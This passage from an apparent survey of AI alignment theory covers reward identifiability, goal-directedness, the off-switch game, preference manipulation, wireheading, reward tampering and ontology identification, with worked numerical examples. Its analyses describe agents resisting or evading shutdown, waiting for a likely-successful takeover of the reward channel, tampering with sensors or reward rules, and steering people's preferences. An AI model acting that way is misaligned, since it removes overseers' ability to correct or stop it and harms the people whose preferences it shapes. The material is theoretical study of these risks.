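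Observing the agent in several environments can remove much of this ambiguity. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) proved in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that, for one standard model of random choice, the agent's behaviour determines its reward function up to a constant if it is observed in two sufficiently different environments, or under two different discount factors in the same environment.

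These results assume that the evaluator has the right planner, but she will never have exactly the right one for people. For instance, most methods assume a constant discount factor, but behavioural research suggests that people don't discount this way. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derive exact conditions for how far behaviour can depart from the standard models before the inferred rewards become unreliable. They doubt that anyone can eliminate ambiguity or errors in the model, except perhaps in very narrow domains.

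### Does it have goals at all?

An evaluator may also want to know whether it makes sense to describe a system as having goals. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that we are justified in attributing goals to something when doing so helps us predict its behaviour. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns this idea into a numerical measure.

In their example, a mouse has cheese on its left or its right with equal probability, and it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The hypothesis that it wants the cheese allows for mistakes, so the evaluator chooses the error rate that fits best, here 20%. She scores each prediction by the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to what the mouse did. The average score is −0.50, compared with −0.69 for guessing at random. The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's goal-directedness towards the cheese. A mouse that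 always goes to the cheese has a goal-directedness of 0.69, the highest possible value for a single choice between two actions.

A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also gets 0.69, because its behaviour is just as predictable. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could make the measure negative for behaviour that does worse than chance.

If the evaluator doesn't know the system's goal, she can try many utility functions and use the one that best predicts its behaviour. But if she includes a function that rewards exactly what the system does, even a robot that only twitches gets the highest possible value.

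Kosoy has proposed an algorithmic definition that avoids this. Roughly, a system is goal-directed if, for some utility function and prior, any program that does as well as the system must be considerably longer than a description of the utility function and prior. The definition excludes the twitching robot because a description of its utility function would have to list its twitches, and a program that performed them would be about as short as the list. It also excludes the chess player who wants to lose but wins most of her games, because very short programs could lose as often as she does. The definition therefore assumes that agents tend to achieve what they want, which is the kind of assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann say we can't learn from behaviour.

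Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that no measure of this kind can be objective. One problem is that the measure of MacDermott and colleagues gives a value of 0 to a mouse searching for cheese in a maze that has none, because nothing the mouse does can affect whether it gets cheese. Another is that the mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and all three goals can lead to the same behaviour. When two mice compete for the cheese, each one's best move depends on what it expects the other to do, and the calculation soon becomes too large to carry out.

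They conclude that such measures describe only how well a formal model fits a system. Dennett's idea implies nearly the same thing, and a good fit can still be useful. If two possible goals would lead to different behaviour, the evaluator can test them, for example by replacing the cheese with some other food. But she can't test them in situations she can't create.

Some researchers study a system's internals instead of its behaviour. Rajcic and Søgaard describe work by Xu and Rivera, who trained classifiers on the internal activity of models that had learned from either sparse or frequent rewards, and treated sparse rewards as a sign of goal-directedness. The classifiers can detect goal-directedness only to the extent that this assumption holds.

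Rajcic and Søgaard also describe a behavioural method that Everitt and colleagues proposed in 2025 to distinguish unwillingness from inability. It first uses controlled environments to estimate what a system can do, then calculates how well the system would do on a larger task if it fully used those abilities. Suppose a robot can find a box 90% of the time and carry it to the door 80% of the time. If the two steps are independent, it should deliver the box 72% of the time. If it manages only 40%, the shortfall suggests it isn't fully pursuing the goal. The comparison works only if the robot does its best in the controlled environments, because holding back there would make it seem more willing than it was.

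## Decisions when preferences are uncertain or change

A person's behavior can be consistent with several different preferences, and a helper may have to act before learning which ones she has. Suppose a household robot can throw out a pile of old papers. Throwing them out is worth 10 to the owner if she considers them clutter and −8 if she considers them keepsakes. Leaving them alone is worth 0, and the robot assigns equal probability to the two cases.

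The simplest rule treats her preferences like an unknown state of the world. Each set of preferences she might have is a candidate utility function, and the robot averages over the candidates: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−8) = 1. This is more than 0, so it throws the papers out. (The rule assumes that one candidate is correct, so it doesn't cover an owner with no settled preference.)

### Learning what someone wants

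A robot that is unsure what throwing out the papers is worth, but expects it to be worth 1 on average, would make the same choice as a robot certain that it is worth exactly 1. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) points out that uncertainty about preferences does not change the decisions of an agent that can never learn more about them. It matters when the agent can find out more, for example by asking.

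Dewey's *Learning What to Value* (2011) defines agents that take this into account. They choose the action with the highest value of

EU(a) = Σ_h P(h | a) × Σ_U P(U | h) × U(h)

Here h is a complete history that might follow action a, and P(U | h) is the probability the agent would give to utility function U after that history. As *Value learners and wireheading* explains, the agent scores each possible future by what it would believe about its goals in that future. If the owner always answers correctly, the robot will throw out clutter and leave keepsakes alone, so asking her is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5.

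But the robot may be able to influence her answer. Suppose it asks "You don't want these old papers, do you?" and she always agrees out of politeness. If the robot believes her, it will be certain that the papers are clutter, so the formula gives the leading question a value of 10. If the robot knew she would agree either way, it would learn nothing from her answer, and the question would have a value of only 1. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, works out when agents have an incentive to steer what they learn in this way, and describes an "indifferent" agent without that incentive.

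An *assistance game* treats the person as a second player. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) introduced the idea with a game in which a human and a robot receive the same payoff. Only the human knows the utility function that determines the payoff, but both know the prior over possible utility functions. Because they share the payoff, the human has a reason to teach the robot what the utility function is, and the robot has a reason to learn it.

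### The off switch

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a game of this kind to ask when a robot would let its owner switch it off. In the example, the robot can throw out the papers at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait. If it waits, the owner can let it continue or switch it off.

Suppose she makes the wrong choice with probability e. Waiting is then worth

0.5 × (1 − e) × 10 + 0.5 × e × (−8) = 5 − 9e

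Acting at once is worth 1, switching off is worth 0, and waiting is worth 5 if she never errs. Waiting remains the best choice while her probability of error, e, is below 4/9. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved in general that waiting for a perfectly rational person to decide is never worse than acting at once or switching off, and that it is strictly better if the robot thinks the act could be either good or bad for her, because her decision gives the robot information about what she wants.

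The margin for error shrinks as the robot becomes more confident that the papers are clutter.

| Probability of clutter | Value of acting at once | Waiting is better if she errs less than |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 44% of the time |
| 0.9 | 8.2 | 8.2% of the time |
| 0.99 | 9.82 | 0.8% of the time |

It can be sensible for a robot not to defer to a person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let the toddler switch it off. A designer could make the robot defer more by making it less confident than the evidence warrants, but it would then be less useful. Interruptions also reduce the owner's payoff. If waiting reduces it by more than 4, acting at once is better even if she never errs.

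The calculation depends on an accurate error rate. If the true rate is 5% but the robot thinks it is 50%, the robot acts at once and gets a value of 1, when waiting would have been worth 4.55. If the true rate is 60% but the robot thinks it is 5%, it waits and gets a value of −0.4.

The owner must also be the robot's best source of information about her preferences. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that if the robot could learn them another way, it might disable the switch, find out what she wants, and then decide for itself.

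### When the robot's candidates are wrong

Suppose a programming error has replaced −8 with +8. The robot then calculates that throwing out the papers is worth 9 on average and that waiting is worth 9 × (1 − e), which is less whenever e is above zero. When the owner reaches for the switch, the robot can only interpret this as a mistake, because she has no reason to stop it under any of its candidates.

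*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) analyses a sign error of this kind. A robot can take a safe course worth 1 or a risky one worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability. In 10% of cases, the robot has a faulty reward function that turns the −50 into +54, so it takes the risky course whatever anyone tells it. The loss of 50 therefore occurs 5% of the time and lowers the average by 2.5. No other outcome is worth more than 2, so the average can't be positive for the human.

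An off switch changes nothing if the robot decides whether to obey it. If the designer instead makes the robot shut down on command, the human can order the safe course and shut down any robot that disobeys. The average value is then 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. But if the faulty robot can avoid situations in which the command works, it will, and the average is negative again. Rewarding the robot for shutting down by as much as it expected to get from continuing removes its reason to disobey the command. But it can still avoid the command if doing so brings even a tiny benefit.

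Carey concludes that the theorems about uncertain agents are no substitute for a working off switch. That seems right, because people need the switch most when something else in the design has failed. He proposes relying on a small module that engineers can verify, instead of on the whole prior and reward function.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) starts from a related negative result, that uncertainty about the state of the world doesn't make an agent *corrigible* (willing to let people correct it or switch it off) if the agent takes its reward function as given. The result is for a set-up in which being switched off yields a reward of 0 forever, some catastrophes mistakenly yield positive rewards, and one action permanently replaces the reward with a number more than twice the usual maximum.

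### When each knows something the other doesn't

Even if its prior is correct and the human is perfectly rational, the robot sometimes shouldn't wait. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant that has code for deleting files. Only the human knows which version of the operating system she has, and only the assistant knows whether the code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

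| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always waits, the human should refuse on version 1.0, where running the code is worth −1 on average, and agree on version 2.0, where it is worth 2. The expected value is then 1. The assistant does better if it runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern. The human still refuses on version 1.0 and agrees on version 2.0, and the expected value rises to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 7/4.

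The assistant can always defer without loss if the human knows everything relevant that the assistant knows. But Garber and colleagues found cases where giving the human more information, or the assistant less, makes the best policy less deferential. Letting them exchange a limited amount of information can have the same effect.

A related proof in *Human Control* (2023) assumes even more. It shows that an assistance-game agent shuts down when it should if four conditions hold, including that the human never requests an unnecessary shutdown and that the agent knows what the human has observed.

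### Putting candidates on one scale

The examples so far have also assumed that 10 and −8 are on the same scale, although they come from different utility functions. Suppose we double every number in the utility function for an owner who treats the papers as keepsakes. This changes none of her own choices. But throwing out the papers is now worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−16) = −3, so the robot should leave them alone if it can't ask.

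This can also change whether the robot should wait. If the owner errs 40% of the time, waiting is worth 1.4 before the doubling, which is better than acting at once. After the doubling, it is worth −0.2, so the robot should switch itself off. The robot cannot learn which scale to use from her choices, however many it observes.

One proposal is to rescale each candidate so that its best available option is worth 1 and its worst is worth 0. With only two options, throwing out the papers and leaving them alone are then equally good. Now suppose the robot can also throw out her photographs. Before rescaling, throwing out both is worth 0 if the papers are clutter and −32 if they are keepsakes. After rescaling, throwing out only the papers is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.875, while leaving everything alone is worth 0.5. Throwing out the papers is now the better choice, only because of an added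 option that is worst or joint worst for every candidate.

Giving every candidate the same variance across the options reduces the effect of a single extreme option. But this requires a way of counting options, and the result can depend on whether throwing out the papers on Monday and throwing them out on Tuesday count as one option or two.

Another idea is to measure in units of something we think matters equally under every candidate, such as an hour of the owner's time. If she would give up ten hours to have clutter removed, or eight hours to save keepsakes, we get 10 and −8. But an hour may matter less to the kind of person who keeps old letters, just as $100 might matter less to the husband if his wife died. A different unit could give different numbers.

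*Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a similar assumption to make several agents' value systems easier to compare. It represents each agent's preferences in terms of shared values such as efficiency, and assumes that all the agents can accept roughly the same measure of each value. A unit of efficiency may still matter more to some agents than to others.

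Finally, the robot could avoid comparing scales by following the most probable candidate. It would then throw out the papers if it thought there was a 51% chance that the owner considered them clutter, even if losing keepsakes would devastate the owner. A probability-weighted vote among the candidates has the same fault whenever there are two candidates and two options.

### Choosing for a different self

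A person can also be unsure of her own preferences. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) proves that, under broad conditions, refining one's values before choosing has positive expected utility, and it recommends refining them and then maximising. If the owner can't remember what the papers are, reading them first can be worth as much to her as a reliable answer is to the robot.

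Knowing what to do is harder when the choice changes what someone wants. Suppose a woman is deciding whether to emigrate. She currently rates life at home at 6 and life abroad at 4. If she moves, she will rate life abroad at 9, and if she stays, her ratings won't change. She now prefers to stay, but if she moved, she would prefer having moved.

Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, argues that she should treat herself as a group of past, present and future selves with different values. He rejects the idea that one true utility function lies behind them all, and proposes a weighted average of the selves' utilities. If w is the weight on her later self, moving is worth

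4 × (1 − w) + 9 × w = 4 + 5w

and staying is worth 6. She should move if w is more than 0.4. With equal weights, moving is worth 6.5.

The average requires a common scale for the different selves. If 9 on the later self's scale corresponds to only 6 on the present self's, moving is worth 5 with equal weights, and she should stay. She also has to choose the weights, which requires a view about what she owes her future self.

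Her approval after the move would be a poor test of whether moving was a good decision. Pettigrew discusses the same problem for nudges, which are changes in how a choice is presented that make people more likely to pick one option. Paul and Sunstein had pointed out that someone may approve of a nudge afterwards only because it changed her values. Pettigrew tries to use his weighted average as a better test. But unless something limits the scale, even a small weight on future selves can make it best to create a self that is very easy to please. With a weight of 0.1 on her later self, the woman should move if that self would rate life abroad above 24.

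### Agents that can rewrite their goals

A machine may be able to change its own utility function directly. Suppose a robot's utility is the number of rooms it cleans, and it can clean three. It could instead rewrite its utility function to give 100 whatever happens.

Everitt and colleagues studied this case in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016). An agent that scores each future with the utility function it will have then prefers the rewrite, since 100 is more than 3. An agent that doesn't realise the rewrite will affect its later behaviour may make it by accident, for instance because the same action has a small benefit. An agent that foresees the effect and uses its present utility function refuses, because its later self would have no reason to clean anything. Everitt and colleagues concluded that the ability to self-modify is harmless only for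 this last kind of agent. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had reached a similar result for agents that modify themselves only if the change is a strict improvement by their present standard.

"Harmless" here means that the agent keeps its original goal. If that goal is wrong, the same argument gives the agent a reason to resist correction. It can therefore be useful for the agent not to foresee a change. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes agents that behave as if nobody will shut them down or modify them, and such agents have no reason to prevent either.

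### Agents that change what people want

Keeping the present standard is less obviously right for people, because they sometimes improve their preferences. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models an AI system whose actions can change both the world and a person's *cognitive state*, which includes their preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, so the same action can score differently depending on which state's function we use.

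In their main example, the system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He scores this at −100 before he believes in them and at 100 afterwards. Suppose doing nothing is worth 0 to him in either state. If the system shows him conspiracy theories for ten turns, the total is −1,000 by his initial preferences and 1,000 by his final ones. If we score each turn by the preferences he has at the start of it, the total is −100 + 9 × 100 = 800.

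Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives for such a system.

| Objective | How it scores each step | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | By the person's preferences at that step | Favours creating preferences that are easy to satisfy |
| Final reward | By the preferences at the end | Ignores every earlier objection |
| Initial reward | By the preferences at the start | Can lock them in, or make the later person miserable |
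| Natural shifts | By the preferences the person would have had without the system | Gives no credit for improving on them, and can still favour influence |
| Constrained real-time | By current preferences, with no influence on how they develop | Often permits only inaction |
| Myopic | By current preferences, looking one step ahead | Misses delayed harm and limits what the system can do |
| Privileged | By one chosen set of preferences | Someone has to choose the set |
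| ParetoUD | By every set of preferences the person could come to have | Often permits only inaction |

Using a person's initial preferences can still lead a system to change them. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to become a poet, but he would dislike the life once he had it. A system that used his initial preferences would push him into poetry and keep him there, although his later self would score each step at −10.

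Making the system plan less far ahead doesn't solve the problem either. With real-time reward, the system benefits from turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist only if it plans at least three steps ahead. A system that plans only one step ahead would leave him alone, but it might show other users clickbait because it ignores the later loss of trust. Carroll and colleagues also proved that, in a simple class of cases where the change is permanent, a system maximising real-time reward will change someone's preferences if it plans far enough ahead and the long-run average reward is higher after the change.

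*ParetoUD*, the paper's own proposal, permits a policy only if every self the person could become considers it at least as good as the system doing nothing. Among those policies, it keeps only the ones that are Pareto optimal across selves rather than environments. It needs no common scale because it never adds one self's score to another's. If we divided the influenced Bob's scores by 1,000, real-time reward would favour the conspiracy theories only after more than 1,000 further turns, while ParetoUD would still rule them out. But if we treat staying as inaction, ParetoUD would also rule out emigration for the woman in the earlier example, because her present self prefers to stay.

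Whether an influence is acceptable depends on more than the numbers. Suppose Bob is instead a child who hates his first piano lesson and loves all the later ones. The mathematics is the same, but many people would approve of the influence. Carroll and colleagues therefore doubt that there is a single correct objective, even for a designer who knows exactly how preferences will change. They remain cautiously optimistic about finding acceptable compromises, because people often help one another without a theory of changing selves.

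### Deciding which changes count

*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) found that people's judgements about who should receive a kidney change in several ways. If someone's answers change because she has thought more about the cases, a system should probably follow the later answers. If they change because she has stopped considering all the information, it should probably use the earlier ones. The answers alone may not show which has happened, so the paper argues that we need to understand what caused the change.

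*Constructive Alignment* (2026) objects to treating preferences as if they exist before a person interacts with a system, because people partly form them through the interaction. A system could then get perfect satisfaction scores either by respecting what people want or by making them want what it offers. This is a good objection to using satisfaction as the only standard, but a designer who accepts it still needs a way to tell acceptable influence from manipulation.

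*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) extends the problem to whole societies whose norms change. It describes how a system's recommendations can contaminate the data later used to train it. People's choices then become more alike, and the system serves them less well. As more people use such systems, it also becomes harder to estimate what anyone would have wanted without them, and both natural shifts and constrained real-time reward require that estimate.

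## Goals about the world rather than about observations

A designer who knows exactly what someone wants still has to turn it into a score. The Legg-Hutter measure and AIXI both use rewards, which are numbers the agent receives as part of its observations. An agent can therefore raise its score either by improving the world or by interfering with what it observes.

Soares gives the example of an agent that sees through a video camera and gets a reward only when the video shows smiling human faces. It can get the most reward by keeping a photograph of smiling faces in front of the lens. Suppose an agent that cheers people up sees smiles on 60% of turns, while an agent with a photograph sees them on every turn. Any score that adds up the rewards ranks the second agent higher, even though it has helped no one.

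Researchers call this *wireheading*, after laboratory rats that neglected eating so they could keep activating a wire connected to their brains' pleasure centres.

### Why penalties don't help

The designer could penalise the agent whenever she notices it interfering with the camera. Soares thinks this might work for a time. But once a capable agent learns that people control its rewards, it would try to keep them satisfied while it looked for a way to take control permanently.

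Suppose honest work earns 0.6 points per turn, control of the camera earns 1 point per turn, and 1,000 turns remain. A successful takeover gains the agent 400 points. If a failed attempt loses the agent 100 points, it should try when its chance of success is above 20%. Raising the penalty to 3,600 points raises that threshold to 90%, so the agent has a reason to behave well until it finds a plan that is very likely to work. The penalty also arrives through the reward channel, so an agent that fully controls the channel never receives it.

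Better sensors make deception harder, but the agent pursues the intended goal only if that is the easiest way to get the reward. Soares concludes that no general fix exists as long as the score depends only on what the agent observes.

Other goals about observations have the same problem. In 2011, Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau imagined a *delusion box* that lets an agent rewrite its own observations. *Model-based Utility Functions*, by Bill Hibbard, sets out their argument. Suppose an agent can get a reward of at most 1, averages 0.6 without the box, and assigns probability P to the box existing. Using the box is worth at least P, and not using it is worth at most 0.6P + (1 − P), so the agent will use the box if P is more than about 71%. Ring and Orseau argued that agents would also use the box if they wanted to reach a goal defined by observations, or to predict their next observation correctly.

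### Scoring the state of the world

The alternative to scoring observations is to score what happens in the environment. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, compare the two approaches using a chess program. A referee looks at the board and gives 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. A program that maximises reward would rewire its sensor to report 1 whatever the referee decides. A program that assigns a utility of 1 to winning positions would try to win, because the sensor reading does not affect its utility.

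A utility function can score several kinds of thing.

| What it scores | Example | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Observations | Smiling faces on the screen | A sensor |
| Histories of actions and observations | Smiling faces on the screen, unless the agent put up a photograph | A number for every possible history |
| States of the environment | People who are smiling | A way to tell which state the environment is in |
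| The agent's own model | People whom the model represents as smiling | A way to find people and smiles in the model |

An agent could also value its own actions, like the robot that only twitches, or its own internal states, which it might then alter directly. An agent's behaviour may not show what it values. For example, an agent that hasn't discovered that a photograph of a smile can produce the same camera image as a smiling person may behave the same whether it values the image or people smiling.

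Scoring states is not enough, because the sensors are part of the state too. Everitt and Hutter point out that "the reward sensor reads 1" is a valid description of a state, and an agent that valued it would rewire its sensor. The utility function must not depend on the sensors, so someone has to separate them from the rest of the state. That is hard if the agent represents the state in a form that people can't read, as a neural network does.

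They also consider a chess program that uses its rewards to learn what it should value. It gives a probability of 2/3 to a utility function under which losing is worth −1, and 1/3 to one under which losing is worth 1. A neutral position is worth 0 under both. If the program loses on purpose and fixes its sensor at 1, it will conclude that losing was good, so it gives this plan a value of 1. The household robot made the same mistake when it asked its owner a leading question.

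Everitt and Hutter solve this by allowing only actions for which the program's predicted rewards match its current beliefs about what it should value. The program assigns a probability of only 1/3 to a loss deserving a reward of 1, so it can't choose an action that makes this reward certain after a loss. Among the actions it can still choose, losing is worth 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, so the neutral position is better. The proof covers only a single action, and the designer has to supply predictions and beliefs that agree whenever the sensors are intact.

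### When the scoring rule is part of the world

The scoring rule can also be part of the world, as it was for the robot that could rewrite its own utility function. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gives the example of a simulated agent that moves rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds, but the rule initially rewards rocks by mistake. If the agent passes the user, the user corrects the rule. The agent can also step on two tiles that switch the reward for rocks or diamonds between −1 and 1.

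| How the agent plans | What it does |
|---|---|
| By the rewards it will receive | Sets both rewards to 1 and collects rocks and diamonds |
| By its present rule, foreseeing that a new rule would change its later actions | Avoids the user and collects rocks |
| By its present rule, as if the rule would never change its later actions | Doesn't avoid the user, and collects diamonds as intended |
| By what the user wants, treating the correction as evidence | Goes to the user at once, then collects diamonds |

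The third and fourth agents do what the designers want only under certain assumptions. The third may still tamper with its rule if the rule affects other things in the world, for example if other agents can read it and cooperate only with agents that have certain goals. The fourth needs a correct account of how the user's corrections relate to what she wants, and it can't learn this from data because it never observes what she wants directly.

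According to the paper, we also can't identify tampering from a description of the environment alone. Someone has to decide which tiles count as the scoring rule, and that the agent should not walk around the user.

### Utility computed from a learned model

An agent that doesn't know its environment can't observe the state directly, so it has to estimate it. Hibbard proposes calculating utility in two steps. The agent first learns a model q from its history h. It then averages over the hidden states z that could lie behind that history:

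u(h) = Σ_z P(z | h, q) × u_q(h, z)

Suppose the agent has put up the photograph, and its model gives a probability of 0.3 that the people behind it are smiling. If smiling people are worth 1 and people who aren't smiling are worth 0, the history is worth 0.3, regardless of what the screen shows.

In one of Hibbard's examples, an agent gets a utility of 1 on each turn that it matches a hidden variable, which it can work out from its sensor readings. It can also overwrite those readings, but it chooses not to, because the variable follows a pattern that has a 1% chance of being disrupted on each turn. Without accurate readings, the agent would gradually lose track of the variable, and its expected utility would fall towards 0.5. In a fully predictable environment, an agent with an accurate model would not have this reason to keep observing. Hibbard argues from examples and does not prove that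 model-based agents never delude themselves.

The designer has to write the utility function before the agent has learned its model, so Hibbard suggests giving the agent a specification to match against the model later. To specify a person, for example, the designer could supply a name, an address and some photographs. If the specification matches nothing in the model, or more than one thing, the agent either fails or keeps looking. A designer who knows nothing about the environment can't write a specification.

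*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) notes that errors in the model also become errors in the utility function. An agent that mistakes mannequins for people may spend its time painting smiles on them, even if it has never tampered with its camera.

### Finding diamonds in a program

Soares shows that the matching can be hard even for a simple goal. Suppose we want an agent to make as much diamond as possible. We can define its score precisely as the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms, added up over time.

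If the agent's model is an arbitrary program, it may not contain anything labelled "carbon". The program might store a list of atoms and their positions, which would let us count the bonds, or it might store the same information in a form that nobody recognises. If the agent chose the program only because it predicts observations well, the agent had no reason to prefer one that we can read.

A better theory of physics can make this harder. Atoms are not basic objects in quantum mechanics, so an agent that adopts it has to find patterns that correspond to atoms, and there may be borderline cases that the original definition doesn't cover. Soares calls the task of finding the goal's objects in the model *ontology identification*. (An ontology is the set of things and states that a model uses to describe the world.)

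People seem to keep their values fairly well when they learn what the things they care about are made of. *Embedded World-Models*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, suggests that this is because what we value exists only in our high-level models. Someone who loves her dog doesn't have to reconsider that love when she learns that the dog is made of quarks. The essay leaves open what should happen to values when the high-level model itself changes.

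### A longer corridor

de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, proposed a way to carry a utility function from an old model to a new one. In his example, an agent believes that it is in a corridor with four cells. It can move left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or at neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells.

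The method looks for two mappings, one from each new cell to a probability distribution over old cells, and one in the opposite direction. To test a pair of mappings, we start in a new cell, translate it into old cells, use the old model to predict the result of a move, and translate the prediction back. We then compare the translated prediction with the new model's prediction. We do the same for every move in both directions, compare what the agent would see in each cell, and add up the errors. A search program starts from random mappings and adjusts them to reduce the total.

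The best mapping from new cells to old ones in ten runs was as follows.

| New cell | Old cell 1 | Old cell 2 | Old cell 3 | Old cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.503 | 0.496 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The utility of a new cell is the average utility of the old cells it maps to. Old cell 4 was worth 1 and the others 0, so new cell 5 is worth 1 and the others 0. The agent goes to the right end, as most people would expect.

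The answer is less obvious if the goal was to stand in old cell 3, which was both third from the left and second from the right. These are different cells in the new corridor, and the agent's original goal doesn't determine which one matters. The mapping assigns a utility of 1 to new cell 4, which is second from the right, and 0.496 to new cell 3, which is third from the left.

The mapping is also inaccurate in the middle of the corridor. A move right from new cell 3 always leads to new cell 4, but the translated prediction gives that outcome a probability of only about 36% and gives the right end about 50%. No mapping could be perfect, because four cells can't behave exactly like five. The search also found several local optima, meaning mappings that no small change would improve, so the agent's new goal could depend on where the search started. De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and impractical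 for large models.

A more basic problem is that the method preserves whatever helps with prediction, which may not be what mattered about the goal. In the nineteenth century, chemists found that the stone people called jade was two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. If an agent that collected jade had never been able to tell them apart, the method would probably give both the same value. A collector might also value them equally, or she might decide she had only ever wanted jadeite.

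### Training a detector

If the model is a neural network, we could train a classifier to detect diamonds from the network's internal activity. A classifier that works well on new examples is evidence that the network has information about diamonds in a form we can use. Hibbard's method has to assume that it does.

A classifier that agrees with people's labels may still have learned the wrong concept. Suppose people label 1,000 scenes from photographs and mistake glass for diamond in five of them. A classifier that detects real diamonds disagrees with five labels, while one that detects whatever people would call a diamond agrees with all 1,000. Training therefore favours the second, and an agent that maximised its output could do well by making convincing glass. Even the right classifier would work only for the network it was trained on, so the agent would face de Blanc's problem again whenever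 it changed its model.

### When a hypothesis stops predicting

Some of AIXI's hypotheses don't describe the whole future, because they are programs that print a few observations and then nothing more. No algorithm can identify all such programs, so AIXI has to include them. Its probabilities for the next observation can therefore add up to less than 1, and Wyeth and Hutter ask what the missing probability means for the value of a policy.

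When a hypothesis gives the possible continuations of a history a total probability below one, the missing probability is usually read as the chance that the agent dies and the history ends. Wyeth and Hutter think it is just as natural to read it as ignorance, meaning that the history continues but the hypothesis doesn't say how. The missing probability could then belong to any continuation, which gives a set of possible probability distributions, called a credal set. The agent can value a policy by its worst case in that set.

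The difference can change which policy is best. In the example where action 2 gives a reward of 2 instead of 1 but may end the interaction, half of the probability is lost each time the agent takes action 2. With the same weights on rewards (1/2, 1/4 and so on), always taking action 1 has a value of 1 under every interpretation.

| Reading of the missing probability | Value of always taking action 2 |
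|---|---|
| The agent dies and gets nothing more | 2/3 |
| Anything could follow, and the lowest possible reward is 1 | 4/3 |
| Anything could follow, and the lowest possible reward is 0 | 2/3 |
| Ignore it, and rescale the other probabilities to add up to 1 | 2 |

If the agent is ignorant but knows that every reward is at least 1, its worst case is a reward of 1 on every later turn, so action 2 is better. If a reward of 0 is also possible, the worst case is as bad as death. Wyeth and Hutter prove that the two readings always agree when utility is the discounted sum of rewards, no reward is negative and 0 is a possible reward. A designer can therefore reverse the agent's choice by adding 0 to the list of possible rewards, even if the agent never receives it.

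The readings also differ when rewards are negative. If the agent receives a reward of −1 every turn, living forever has a total value of −1, while dying before the first reward has a value of 0, so an agent that reads the missing probability as death will look for ways to die. An agent that assumes the worst gains nothing by doing so, because the worst continuation is at least as bad as staying alive.

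Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match a real chance of death. A program may stop only because it is a bad model. But they say that ignorance alone doesn't justify assuming the worst, and that a well-justified way of rescaling the probabilities might be better.

Their results require the utility function to be continuous, which means roughly that events in the very distant future make little difference to it. Without this condition, there may be no best policy. Suppose an agent can press a button once, and pressing it on turn t is worth 1 − 1/t. Waiting one more turn is always better, but an agent that always waits gets nothing. An agent that only cared whether it ever pressed the button would have a best policy, but its utility function still wouldn't be continuous, because however long it had gone without pressing, it could still succeed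 later.

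## Agents that are part of their environment

AIXI can work out what each possible action would lead to because its hypotheses are programs that take an action as input. The world that contains a real machine has no such input. It computes the machine's action along with everything else, so we can't feed in a different action to find out what it would have led to.

### A box that measures heat

Soares describes a game in which the separation between agent and environment fails completely. An agent faces a box of ten prizes. Action P takes one prize. Action X cracks the box open and takes all ten, but working out how to do it requires a very long computation. The box contains a thermometer and destroys its prizes if the agent gives off too much heat.

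| What the agent does | Action | Prizes |
|---|---|---|
| Takes one prize without much thought | P | 1 |
| Works out how to open the box and stays cool | X | 10 |
| Works out how to open the box and overheats | X | 0 |
| Overheats, gives up and tries to take one prize | P | 0 |

In the Legg-Hutter measure, the environment receives only the agent's action, so it can't give ten prizes to one agent and none to another when both take action X after the same history. Adding the agent's temperature as a second input would not help much, because the agent doesn't choose its temperature. The thinking that leads to its choice heats it up, and whether it could have taken all ten prizes depends on its hardware.

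Russell and Subramanian's standard does better here because it compares whole programs on a fixed machine, so the comparison can include the heat each program produces. But someone has to decide which part of the world is the machine, and an agent already running can use the comparison only by asking what would happen if its program did something else.

### Conditioning on the act

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, write expected utility in a form that leaves this question open:

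EU(a) = Σₒ P(a ↪ o) × U(o)

Here P(a ↪ o) is the probability that outcome o would happen if the agent took action a. Several well-known decision theories share this formula and differ only in what the arrow means.

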